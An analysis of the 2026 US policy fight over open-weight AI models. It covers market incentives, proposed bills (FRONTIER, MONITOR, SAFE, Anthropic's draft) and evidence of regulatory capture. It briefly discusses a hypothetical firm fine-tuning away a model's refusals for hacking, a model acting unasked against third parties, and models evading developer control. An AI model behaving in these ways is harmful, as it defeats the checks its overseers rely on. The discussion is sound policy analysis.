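### Why Nvidia and cloud companies profit from free models

Stigler wrote that butter producers want to suppress margarine, a substitute for butter, and encourage the production of bread, a complement that people eat with it. An open model is a substitute for a closed model but a complement to chips and cloud services, because anyone who runs it needs computing power.

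In the worked example, users of open models spend $150 million a year, all of it on running the models. After the ban, the 30 trillion tokens that move to closed models cost $120 million to run. Chip makers and cloud companies would therefore lose $30 million of business, while developers of closed models would gain $180 million in profit. If more than 75% of use moved to closed models rather than stopping, spending on computing would rise, because closed models cost more to run in the example.

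Lower prices appear to increase the use of AI models. On OpenRouter, the average price fell by 84% between early January and late November, while the number of paid tokens grew 52-fold and total spending grew 8.4-fold. Some of that growth came from better models and the spread of agents.

Nvidia has other reasons to favour open models. They let thousands of businesses run their own AI systems, which makes Nvidia less dependent on a few very large customers, some of which design their own chips. Nvidia also gives away models of its own, which it can afford to do if they lead people to buy more chips. One of them, Nemotron 3 Ultra, was the ninth most used model in the week to 7 December, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*.

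Cloud companies can host many open models without sharing revenue with the developer. But anyone else can host the same models and charge less, which limits how much the cloud companies gain. OpenRouter counted 131 companies running models on its service, up from 78 a year earlier. Lambert identifies Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI as companies whose success depends closely on open models, so a broad ban could ruin them.

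Microsoft and Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, would lose less because they also sell closed models. They still benefit from offering customers an alternative to those models, especially when a closed developer sets the price that every cloud company charges for its model.

An Interconnects article on open and closed models predicts that the companies with the best models will form an oligopoly, while businesses built on open models will earn more in total but split the money among many firms. If so, each closed developer has more at stake than most open-model businesses, and more reason to pay for lobbying. Nvidia is an exception because it sells chips to so many of those businesses.

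### Start-ups and other business users

Most start-ups buy access to models or run them, so they lose when prices rise. A few develop open-weight models themselves. American developers such as Arcee AI and Reflection could win customers if the government banned only Chinese models, but a ban on publishing weights would threaten their whole business.

Large companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen, could lose too. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a proposal, which officials discussed in November, to make such companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb could keep using Qwen at its low price, but would risk losing customers who objected. American developers of closed models could therefore gain business even without a ban.

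### Researchers and poorer countries

Researchers' losses hardly appear in market data, because a laboratory that downloads a model and studies it on its own computers buys no tokens. Other people may also benefit from its discoveries. A ban on purchasing Chinese models might barely affect this work, but a ban on publishing weights would stop researchers from getting new models to study.

People in poorer countries have more to gain from low prices, and open models can also help local companies learn. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) argues that even partly open models can cut costs, build skills and transfer technology to companies outside the leading firms. Foster is also wary of the leading firms' power, and cites critics who think these firms use openness to strengthen their position. For example, a local company using an open model may still have to rent foreign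 computing power.

An American ban on using Chinese models wouldn't apply to users in Kenya or Indonesia. They would lose more if the United States stopped its developers from publishing model weights, because they would have fewer suppliers and depend more on China.

### Chinese developers

Chinese developers have the most users to lose. According to 凤凰网科技, seven of the ten most used open-weight developers on OpenRouter are in China, and their models process 83% of the service's open-weight tokens. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that six Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the service's 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November.

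Chinese developers don't always earn revenue when people use their models, because an American company can host a published Chinese model and keep what its customers pay. If the United States banned Chinese models, their developers would lose direct sales there, as well as influence and future customers.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term cost to developers, who publish models anyway because of longer-term gains. A lasting ban in a large market would reduce those gains and could lead some developers to stop publishing. State support may make other developers less sensitive to lost income. Artzi thinks Chinese industrial policy probably plays a part, but notes that outsiders can't tell how much.

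Chip controls may worry a company like Alibaba more than an American ban on its Qwen models. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services reached nearly 61 billion yuan ($9 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, up 53% from a year earlier. Much of its AI-related cloud revenue comes from China, where an American ban would not apply. But Alibaba warned that the November rule on renting chips abroad could affect its plans for new data centres outside China.

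## Which developers would the bills of 2026 burden?

Whether safety testing drives out small developers depends on which companies a law covers and what they must do before and after release. The most detailed federal proposal of 2026, the FRONTIER Act, puts its heaviest duties on companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. Under the version introduced in July, a start-up that published a powerful model would have to write a report about it but would not have to test it. Two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, are stricter and could prevent the release of some open-weight models.

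None of the three bills had become law by 4 December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. The sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.

### The federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three bills have the same basic design, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would arrange for advanced models to be evaluated and the government could block dangerous ones. A fourth proposal, which Anthropic wrote and Politico published in October, would give the government less power.

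| Proposal | Models covered | Checks | Power to block a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | A public report by every developer; independent verification for the largest | Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | July version in committee; Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Independent verification and official approval before release | The regulator can refuse approval | Senator Adam Schiff has introduced it |
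| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside companies test models before internal or outside use | Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers' models | Periodic evaluation by outside evaluators | The government, after showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Anthropic has circulated it to lawmakers |

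Hashim and colleagues mention no exemption in MONITOR or SAFE for small developers, universities or open weights, though either bill may contain one. The July text of FRONTIER is much more specific about who must do what.

That text would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office gives the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of the text's targets. Trahan's revision, MONITOR and SAFE all leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer might have to satisfy several states as well as the federal regulator. One of those states could be Massachusetts, where Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed versions of a bill. The July text would have barred the state from adding duties in those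 three areas.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Its financial thresholds cover the previous 36 months and include a developer's affiliates.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
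| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register and pay a fee |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a government-licensed organisation to assess its safety work at least every six months |

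The bill does not specifically exempt universities or open-weight developers. Few universities could afford to train a model above the computing threshold, so the bill would not apply to most of them. An open-weight developer that gave its models away and took in less than $50 million over three years would not count as large, and so would avoid the upper tiers, even if it had spent $2 billion. Meta and Google could not avoid those tiers this way for their open-weight models, because the bill counts the whole company's revenue.

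The computing threshold may miss some of the models that started the dispute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter the model uses. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. That is nearly 11 times as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Reinforcement learning would add to K3's total, but the model could still fall below the threshold despite performing nearly as well as the best American systems.

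This problem would probably grow, because developers keep getting better results from the same amount of computing. The July text lets the regulator raise the threshold as technology changes but not lower it. A model trained in 2028 with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations might be more dangerous than anything available today, and its developer would have no duties under the bill.

The July text also says that an assessment of a model's catastrophic risk, which is meant to measure marginal risk, doesn't count information the public can get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer could therefore cite a textbook, but not an earlier AI model, to have information excluded. This would help prevent the build-up of small risks Bengio and colleagues warned about. But elsewhere the definition covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available",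 and a developer might argue that anything a downloadable model can do is public.

### A start-up publishes its weights

Suppose a start-up has spent $300 million and earned $20 million over three years. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. A security firm then fine-tunes the model so that it no longer refuses hacking requests, and sells the modified version.

Under FRONTIER's July text, the start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one. Before or when it releases the weights, it must publish a report covering matters such as the model's intended use and any restrictions. The report must also include the results of any risk assessments the start-up made under its safety framework, but only large developers have to write a framework, so the start-up could comply without testing the model for dangerous abilities. If it published nothing, it would risk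 a penalty of up to $1 million a day. At the maximum, 20 days of penalties would equal three years of its revenue.

The security firm's duties depend on an unclear definition. The computing total for a model includes the original training and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the start-up's training counts towards the modified version, the security firm has trained a frontier model and must publish its own report, even if its fine-tuning took a tiny fraction of the computing power. If only the firm's own work counts, it has no duties under the bill. Under the first reading, thousands of small businesses that adapt open-weight models could count as frontier developers, at least if they offered the results to others.

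The bill itself would not require either company to compensate victims. If a criminal used the modified model to shut down a port, the port's owners would have to rely on ordinary law, such as negligence. The security firm would be easier to blame than the start-up because it removed the safeguards, but a court might also ask whether the start-up should have expected someone to remove them.

The start-up could meet most of its duties after release, because they consist mainly of reporting what it learns. Reporting serious incidents could be awkward, though, because they include any "unauthorized" modification of a frontier model's weights. If its licence forbids users to remove safeguards, the start-up might have to file a report within 72 hours each time it learned that someone had done so. A developer with a permissive licence would have fewer reports to file.

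A very large developer that published the same model would face a harder problem. Its licensed assessor must report within seven days of concluding that earlier safety measures are no longer adequate. The developer then has a week to describe its planned response. For published weights, it could offer little beyond a warning and a safer new version. It could still file the description on time, and the penalties in the July text are mainly for missing or false reports. Later regulations could require actual repairs, which would make publishing weights much riskier for Meta or Google.

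Under MONITOR, the start-up would need approval before publishing its model, if the model was advanced enough for the bill to cover. It could apply like any closed developer, but officials might refuse because they could never recall the model once it was published. Or they might insist on safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which developers don't yet know how to guarantee. The security firm would need its own approval only if its version counted as a new model. If it didn't, the firm could remove safeguards the officials had approved.

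SAFE would have the government test the start-up's model against official standards, so the start-up would learn before release whether the model met them and might not have to pay private evaluators. Its liability rule is harder to apply. Hashim and colleagues write that developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If the security firm's modified version broke into a stranger's network without anyone asking it to, the victim would want to know which company counted as the developer. The start-up can't see or correct that version, but the security firm can at least monitor the copies it runs.

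The rule appears to cover the port case less well. A criminal who tells a model to attack a port intends the attack, so the model does what its user intended. Such deliberate misuse is the main fear about open weights, and SAFE would have to address it through testing before release.

Anthropic's draft relies on periodic evaluation. If evaluators examined the start-up's model only after the start-up had published the weights, they could warn the government about a danger, but nobody could withdraw the weights.

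### Emergency orders

The July text of FRONTIER lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The power covers the start-up in the example as well as larger developers. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final one lasts 90 days but can be renewed.

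An order would also apply to versions that someone had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, and to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. A cloud company that hosted the model in partnership with the start-up would probably have to stop, while someone who had already downloaded the weights and worked independently probably would not. The start-up could comply by taking down its own copies, which is more realistic than the duties in California's SB 1047 that worried open-weight developers, but the order would leave independent users' copies in use.

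For closed models, the power would have more procedural limits than the one the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. Under FRONTIER, he would have had to describe where the risk came from and what would end the order. Anthropic could have asked for a hearing where the department would have had to produce its evidence, with a decision due within 30 days. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would have been poor evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

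The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to restrict a model for other reasons, such as keeping technology from a foreign army. A developer could ask a court to lift a provisional order only if it had a constitutional claim. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model off the market for 45 days, more than twice as long as Fable was unavailable.

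### Was Anthropic's draft too weak?

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's account of the draft. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they evaluated could pay them as long as payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

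In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. He also feared that passing a weak law would prevent a stronger one.

FRONTIER's July text uses the same figures for the size of the harm as Anthropic's draft, 50 people and $1 billion, but it covers more causes, including chemical and nuclear weapons. It also requires evaluators to get a licence and prove their independence from the industry, and it lets the Commerce Secretary act first and defend the decision later. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's draft would make the government persuade a court before it could block a model. That would clearly slow officials down, since in June they took two Anthropic models offline within hours. Hashim's comparison with current law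 is less certain, because the legal basis for the June order was doubtful.

An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies" that the company had promoted since June. The Next Web also reported that Anthropic called a passage overriding some state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Safety and consumer groups had already set out what they considered the minimum in a September letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which published the letter. They asked for binding safety standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and no federal override of strong state laws. Anthropic's draft failed to meet at least the third demand. SAFE comes closest to meeting all three, while FRONTIER has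 no binding federal safety standards even after its revision. In the July text, large developers choose the risk thresholds in their own frameworks, subject to the regulator's minimum requirements.

Some of the same groups supported FRONTIER as an improvement on earlier proposals. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that signed the September letter, backed the bill after its sponsors changed an earlier draft. In a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the policy group AVERI called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date but wanted further changes. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the July version for overriding state laws and giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

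FRONTIER could lose Republican votes over stronger provisions. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the Republicans Jay Obernolte, Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin among the sponsors of the July version. Obernolte led that version with Trahan but has not formally joined the revised one, although Trahan says they are still talking. Of the three current proposals, only SAFE has a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy.

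### Slowing down the largest developers

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They did not ask for limits on open weights.

SAFE is the first bill to take up this idea directly. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve or how much computing power and other resources go into them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Most of SAFE's measures would start after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

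Dario Amodei proposed something similar in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asked for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading companies, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but he suggested making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. His proposals went further than the draft Anthropic was circulating in October, which would have let the government block a model's release or use.

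The wait would first burden the company with the strongest model, which could easily be Anthropic. Competitors with weaker models could use the time to catch up. The rule would hardly affect a start-up that adapted other companies' models, unless it built a much stronger model itself. But the wait would be difficult to combine with open release. If Meta published a much stronger model, it would have to wait before using the model for research, while a developer in China could download it and start the same day.

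David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to a December Axios article. He had objected in August that a federal testing agency would delay models in long queues.

His complaint about queues fits MONITOR, which would make developers wait for approval. It fits FRONTIER's July text poorly, because a developer could release a model as soon as it had published its report. The strength of the capture charge also depends on the bill. FRONTIER would make the largest companies pay for the most expensive checks and require only a report from start-ups, so it would do little to raise small competitors' costs. The July text would still have benefited the large companies in other ways, by protecting them from some state laws and from improvised federal orders. A licensing law that charged every developer the same amount would deserve much more suspicion.

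Meanwhile, the Trump administration is demanding some outside checks without a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the largest developers already have auditors when Congress returns to these bills, a legal duty to hire them would add little to their costs, while a smaller developer newly covered by the law would have to pay the full cost.

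### A safe harbour for open weights

The Manhattan Institute has proposed a safe harbour that would instead give American open-weight developers legal protection if they met set conditions. This could suit the start-up in the example because the company would know before release what it had to do, rather than finding out afterwards what a court thought it should have done.

The conditions might include testing the model with its safeguards removed, publishing the results, and withholding the weights if the model exceeded a set level of danger. A start-up that met them would not be liable for the security firm's later changes, though the firm itself still could be.

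FRONTIER's July text already offers similar protection to the licensed organisations that assess very large developers. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an assessor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill gives the developers no such protection.

A safe harbour would shift some losses to victims. If the security firm went bankrupt after the attack on the port, and the police never found the attacker, the port's owners might recover nothing. Congress could require developers to carry insurance or pay into a compensation fund, but either would restore some of the cost the safe harbour was meant to remove. The tests would also need regular updates, because a model that passed in 2026 might become more dangerous when someone found a better way to fine-tune it.

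## Are safety arguments a cover for commercial aims?

There is little evidence that companies invented their safety arguments to win business. But most companies ask for rules that suit them, and companies that oppose restrictions do this as much as supporters do.

### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards an industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To prove it, a critic has to do three things:

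- say what the public interest requires, in terms that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry acted deliberately and plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Many accusations show only that a rule suits a company. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), a chapter of the same book, lists other reasons a rule might suit an industry. For example, officials may be representing the people who elected them, or the public and the industry may want the same thing. Carpenter and Moss also quote the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is "virtually certain to succeed". Knowing who would gain from a ban on open-weight models therefore doesn't reveal why anyone proposed it.

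One of Carpenter and Moss's examples resembles the dispute over AI testing. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large American textile companies stopped asking for changes to the limits on cotton dust once they had complied with them. He inferred that the companies valued the limits as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, broad public support or the difficulty of changing any American law could also explain the companies' silence. Anthropic and OpenAI already test their models, so their support for a testing law would be just as ambiguous.

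Even a revealing letter may be weak evidence that an industry has captured its regulator. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway regulator, because its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have repeatedly cited the letter as evidence of capture, but it shows only what one man with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

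By this standard, nobody can yet show that companies have used safety arguments to capture American policy on open weights. Congress has passed none of the bills, and the Trump administration backed away from restricting Chinese models. The better candidates for capture are cases in which governments loosened rules. European negotiators kept binding duties for general-purpose models but exempted many open models from some of those duties after Mistral and others lobbied for looser rules. In the United States, the Commerce Department withdrew the AI diffusion framework after Nvidia campaigned against it. A critic would still have to show that the stricter rules would have served the public better and that lobbying helped to defeat them.

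Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces a regulation's benefits but the public is still better off than without it, and strong when the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. In ProMarket, Carpenter wrote that capture alone rarely justifies dismantling a whole regulatory system. If Anthropic shaped a testing law to favour itself, Congress might do better to amend the law than to repeal it.

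### What researchers have measured

Evidence in this field has long been weak, as Moss and Carpenter acknowledge in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*. Three studies have looked for industry influence on AI policy.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with congressional staff, academics and experts at think tanks and other groups. Most of the experts feared that the industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three of the interviews covered companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of the experts in them doubted that it mattered. One said that developers had not yet turned AI into a successful business, and so were not trying to protect one through regulation. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run cost a billion dollars.

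Both reasons are weaker now that Anthropic and OpenAI have large businesses to protect and open-weight models compete with theirs at a fraction of the price.

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, more often than any other channel of influence. Agenda-setting means shaping which problems officials consider and which solutions seem normal, for example by publishing a voluntary safety policy that lawmakers then use as a model. Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time, and they collected opinions about influence rather than measuring it.

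In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 tactics they call mechanisms of capture, and found 249 instances. They drew 25 articles from a collection that researchers had assembled and 75 from Reuters coverage between October 2023 and March 2025, around three AI summits and the EU AI Act negotiations. The most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, and that it is red tape, which appeared in 15. Both are arguments for looser rules, which fits what Wei's experts feared.

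The counts depend heavily on judgement. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same tactics for 21 articles and entirely different ones for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The choice of articles mattered too, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection but in 3% of the Reuters articles. A private meeting counts as an instance whether or not it changed anything, and Birhane and colleagues don't claim that the tactics caused any regulatory outcome.

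The third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), tested whether businesses gain influence by supplying officials with more technical information than anyone else. It examined 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 dockets, the files that American agencies open for proposed rules and requests for information. Comments from government bodies, civil society groups, trade associations and universities cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Individuals cited 38% fewer sources than businesses.

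These results give little support to the idea that businesses capture regulators through public comments alone. But they don't show that businesses had weaker arguments, because a comment with two good sources can be better than one with twenty poor ones. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used their sources or whether the comments persuaded officials. Companies may also leave it to their trade associations to cite sources. Those associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did.

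When businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with about 39% for universities. Officials therefore have reason to check company research carefully, although peer review is often slow and some of the papers may be sound. Public comments are also only one way to influence policy, and export controls, which the government used against Anthropic in June, usually involve none.

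### Safety as a reason for more rules, or fewer

Thomas Metcalf's paper *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) warns that powerful organisations could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, his reasons are that the subject is technical, the stakes are high, and a few companies hold much of the power. The summary adds that he finds the existing proposals for preventing capture inadequate. The R Street Institute, a think tank that is wary of AI regulation, describes safety campaigners as the "Baptists" in Yandle's theory, whose sincere concern helps companies with less noble aims. Neither argument establishes that a particular company has exploited safety concerns in this way.

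*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how safety work can also help companies avoid regulation. A developer that publishes its model weights may present this as a contribution to research and then ask for an exemption from the law. A developer that tests its models can promise to add safeguards if a test finds a dangerous ability, and then argue that such promises make binding rules unnecessary.

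One of Yew and Judge's examples is Anthropic's 2024 response to California's SB 1047, in which the company said that the immaturity of AI testing "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". A safety measure can work well and still help a company avoid regulation, and Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests are useless or that companies publish weights in bad faith.

National security arguments can also be a cover for commercial aims. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) criticises the belief that removing AI oversight makes a country safer by helping it outpace its rivals, and argues that a race without safeguards endangers every country in it. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz relied on a version of the belief it criticises when they argued in 2025 that open American models would help the United States compete with China.

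### Five checks on six companies

None of this research tests what a particular company says about access to models. Five questions can go some way towards that:

1. Does the restriction fit the stated risk?
2. Would it bind the company that asks for it?
3. Did the company hold the view before it paid?
4. Do its private requests match its public ones?
5. Would a milder rule do as well?

Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for restrictions, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have mostly opposed them. The same questions apply to companies that oppose restrictions. For example, does openness bring the security benefit that the company claims, and would a narrower exemption protect that benefit equally well? A company whose argument fails these tests may still be right about the policy.

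### Does the request fit the risk?

Anthropic's requests fit its stated fears fairly well. Tests would check both open and closed models for the dangerous abilities it describes, and chip controls would slow Chinese military AI along with commercial AI. A crackdown on distillation fits less closely. It would slow Chinese developers, but it would also protect Anthropic's investment in research from competitors that pose no threat.

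In 2025, OpenAI proposed that the United States and its allies ban Chinese models that violate privacy and create security risks. The privacy argument applies to DeepSeek's app, but not to copies of R1 that American companies run on their own machines.

Nvidia and Microsoft argued in the July letter that defenders need open weights. This argument applies much better to hacking than to biological weapons, because vaccines take far longer to deliver than software patches.

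Meta and Andreessen Horowitz claim that open American models help the United States compete with China, but Chinese developers can download those models too. The claim therefore depends on the United States gaining more from their publication than China does.

### Would the rule bind the company?

Mandatory testing and the wait of 60 to 90 days that Dario Amodei proposed in November would both bind Anthropic. The wait would first affect whichever company had the strongest model. But Anthropic already tests its models, so a testing law would raise its costs less than those of a competitor starting from nothing. One of Wei's interviewees suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law for this reason. Chip controls and penalties for distillation would mainly bind other companies.

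The licences that Sam Altman requested in 2023 would have applied to OpenAI, although he had future systems in mind. By contrast, a ban on Chinese models would place almost no burden on OpenAI.

Opponents of restrictions offer to accept few duties themselves. The July letter asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, which Nvidia and Microsoft would be well placed to sell. Microsoft belongs to the Business Software Alliance, which accepts narrow safeguards for the riskiest frontier models, though Microsoft may not share that position. Meta fought SB 1047, which would have applied to its own models.

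Andreessen Horowitz does somewhat better on this check than its opposition to model rules might suggest, because it wants the company that brings a product to market to be liable for harm in most cases. Those companies would probably include start-ups it has invested in.

### Did the view come before the interest?

Four of the companies have changed either their position or their reasons for it.

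| Company | Earlier | Later | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2024: too early for prescriptive law | 2026: mandatory tests for capable models | Open-weight models had become better at hacking and stronger competitors |
| OpenAI | 2023: licences for the most capable models | 2025: approval before release would be "disastrous" | States had proposed binding rules; a new administration opposed them |
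| Meta | 2024: openness helps innovation and competition | 2025: openness helps the country compete with China | DeepSeek had released R1; a new administration had taken office |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 2024: openness helps innovation and competition | 2025: openness helps the country compete with China | As for Meta |

OpenAI's record looks worst, because it called for licensing when no such law was close to passing, then opposed a milder state bill that might have passed. It could reasonably say that it had always wanted federal rules rather than state ones, but that doesn't explain why Altman later rejected federal approval as well.

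Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, well before the argument about China became useful in Washington. According to Wei and colleagues, Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would donate to candidates who shared its opposition to what it called misguided regulation. Both firms later used the China argument to support aims they already had, which makes it less persuasive as an account of their motives.

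Nvidia sold AI chips and Microsoft sold cloud computing before the dispute over open weights began, so neither has an earlier, disinterested position to compare with its present one.

The timing of Anthropic's call for tests doesn't show whether its motive is safety or commercial advantage. A better open-weight model is both more dangerous and a stronger competitor, so a company worried about safety or competition would ask for tests at about the same time.

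The same problem affects individuals. Dean Ball had posts at three policy organisations when he wrote *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). He judged that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed their marginal risks, and added that this could change. By July 2026 he worked for OpenAI and called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". His new job may have influenced him, but so may newer models. He may also not have changed his mind, since an open model could slow the industry down and still do more good than harm.

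### Do private requests match public ones?

Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A post on the forum LessWrong, *reverse regulatory capture*, gives OpenAI as an example, reporting that it lobbied the European Union not to classify GPT as "high risk", a label that would have brought strict legal duties. The report is second-hand, but if it is accurate, OpenAI was resisting obligations in Brussels that were consistent with what Altman requested in Washington.

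The clearest evidence about Anthropic is a draft bill that the company circulated and Politico published in October. In June, Amodei had publicly asked for government power to block models that posed unacceptable risks. The draft would have let officials block a model only after showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. This mismatch counts against Anthropic, but it also fits badly with the theory that the company wants heavy regulation to crush smaller competitors, because the bill it circulated privately was less strict than what Amodei had asked for in public.

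The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI privately sought restrictions on Chinese models, but this proves little about whether their safety arguments are a cover for commercial aims. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Amodei had denied only that Anthropic sought a ban, not that it sought other restrictions.

The Times reported that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta privately prepared a case against restrictions. This matches the companies' public position, since they then signed a public letter arguing against restrictions.

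Andreessen Horowitz is harder to judge. It opposes bans on open models, but outsiders can't tell whether it helped pay for Build American AI's campaign to present Chinese AI as a threat.

This check has the least public evidence, because disclosure rules leave out many private requests. Much of what the public knows comes from leaks, such as the leak of Anthropic's draft bill. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta may look consistent partly because fewer of their private requests have reached the press.

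### Would a milder rule do?

Anthropic's case for government penalties is weaker than it was in July. Penalties would add much less protection if Anthropic's technical defences against distillation work as well as it says and other developers adopt similar ones.

Its case for compulsory testing is stronger. Ball proposed instead that government-authorised private bodies certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several bodies would compete, with safeguards to stop them from lowering their standards to win business. This would burden small developers less, since they could opt out, but so could a developer that expected its model to fail. A Chinese company with few assets in the United States would also gain little from protection against American lawsuits. Voluntary certification would therefore probably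 miss some of the most dangerous models.

Congress could address the privacy concern behind OpenAI's 2025 proposal with a milder rule that limits the transfer of Americans' data to China but leaves people free to run Chinese models on their own machines. This rule would not address hidden faults in the weights, which would need a separate test.

Opponents of restrictions could often protect what they value by asking for a narrower exemption. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require only a report from most start-ups, so Andreessen Horowitz doesn't need to oppose every rule on model development to protect them. Meta could ask for duties that end on the day a model is released. A three-month delay for the most capable models would still leave Nvidia's and Microsoft's customers with open weights, though they would have to wait for the newest ones. The July letter opposes "premature" restrictions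 but doesn't specify when a restriction would be timely, so it is unclear whether its signatories would accept such a delay.

Dickinson would rely on general law on fraud and harm, which he thinks courts can adapt to new technology. He also doubts that legislators can know enough about a fast-moving field to write good rules for it. That is a serious objection to a fixed computing threshold, which may soon miss dangerous models. His argument is less persuasive for pandemics or attacks by anonymous foreigners, because a court can act only after the harm and only against someone it can reach.

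### Why an interested company may be right

An argument can serve a company's commercial interests and still be correct. The British government found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 at attacking networks, and that finding is true whether or not Anthropic gains from it. Similarly, Nvidia profits from selling chips, but a hospital with its own copy of a model can still keep patient data on its own machines.

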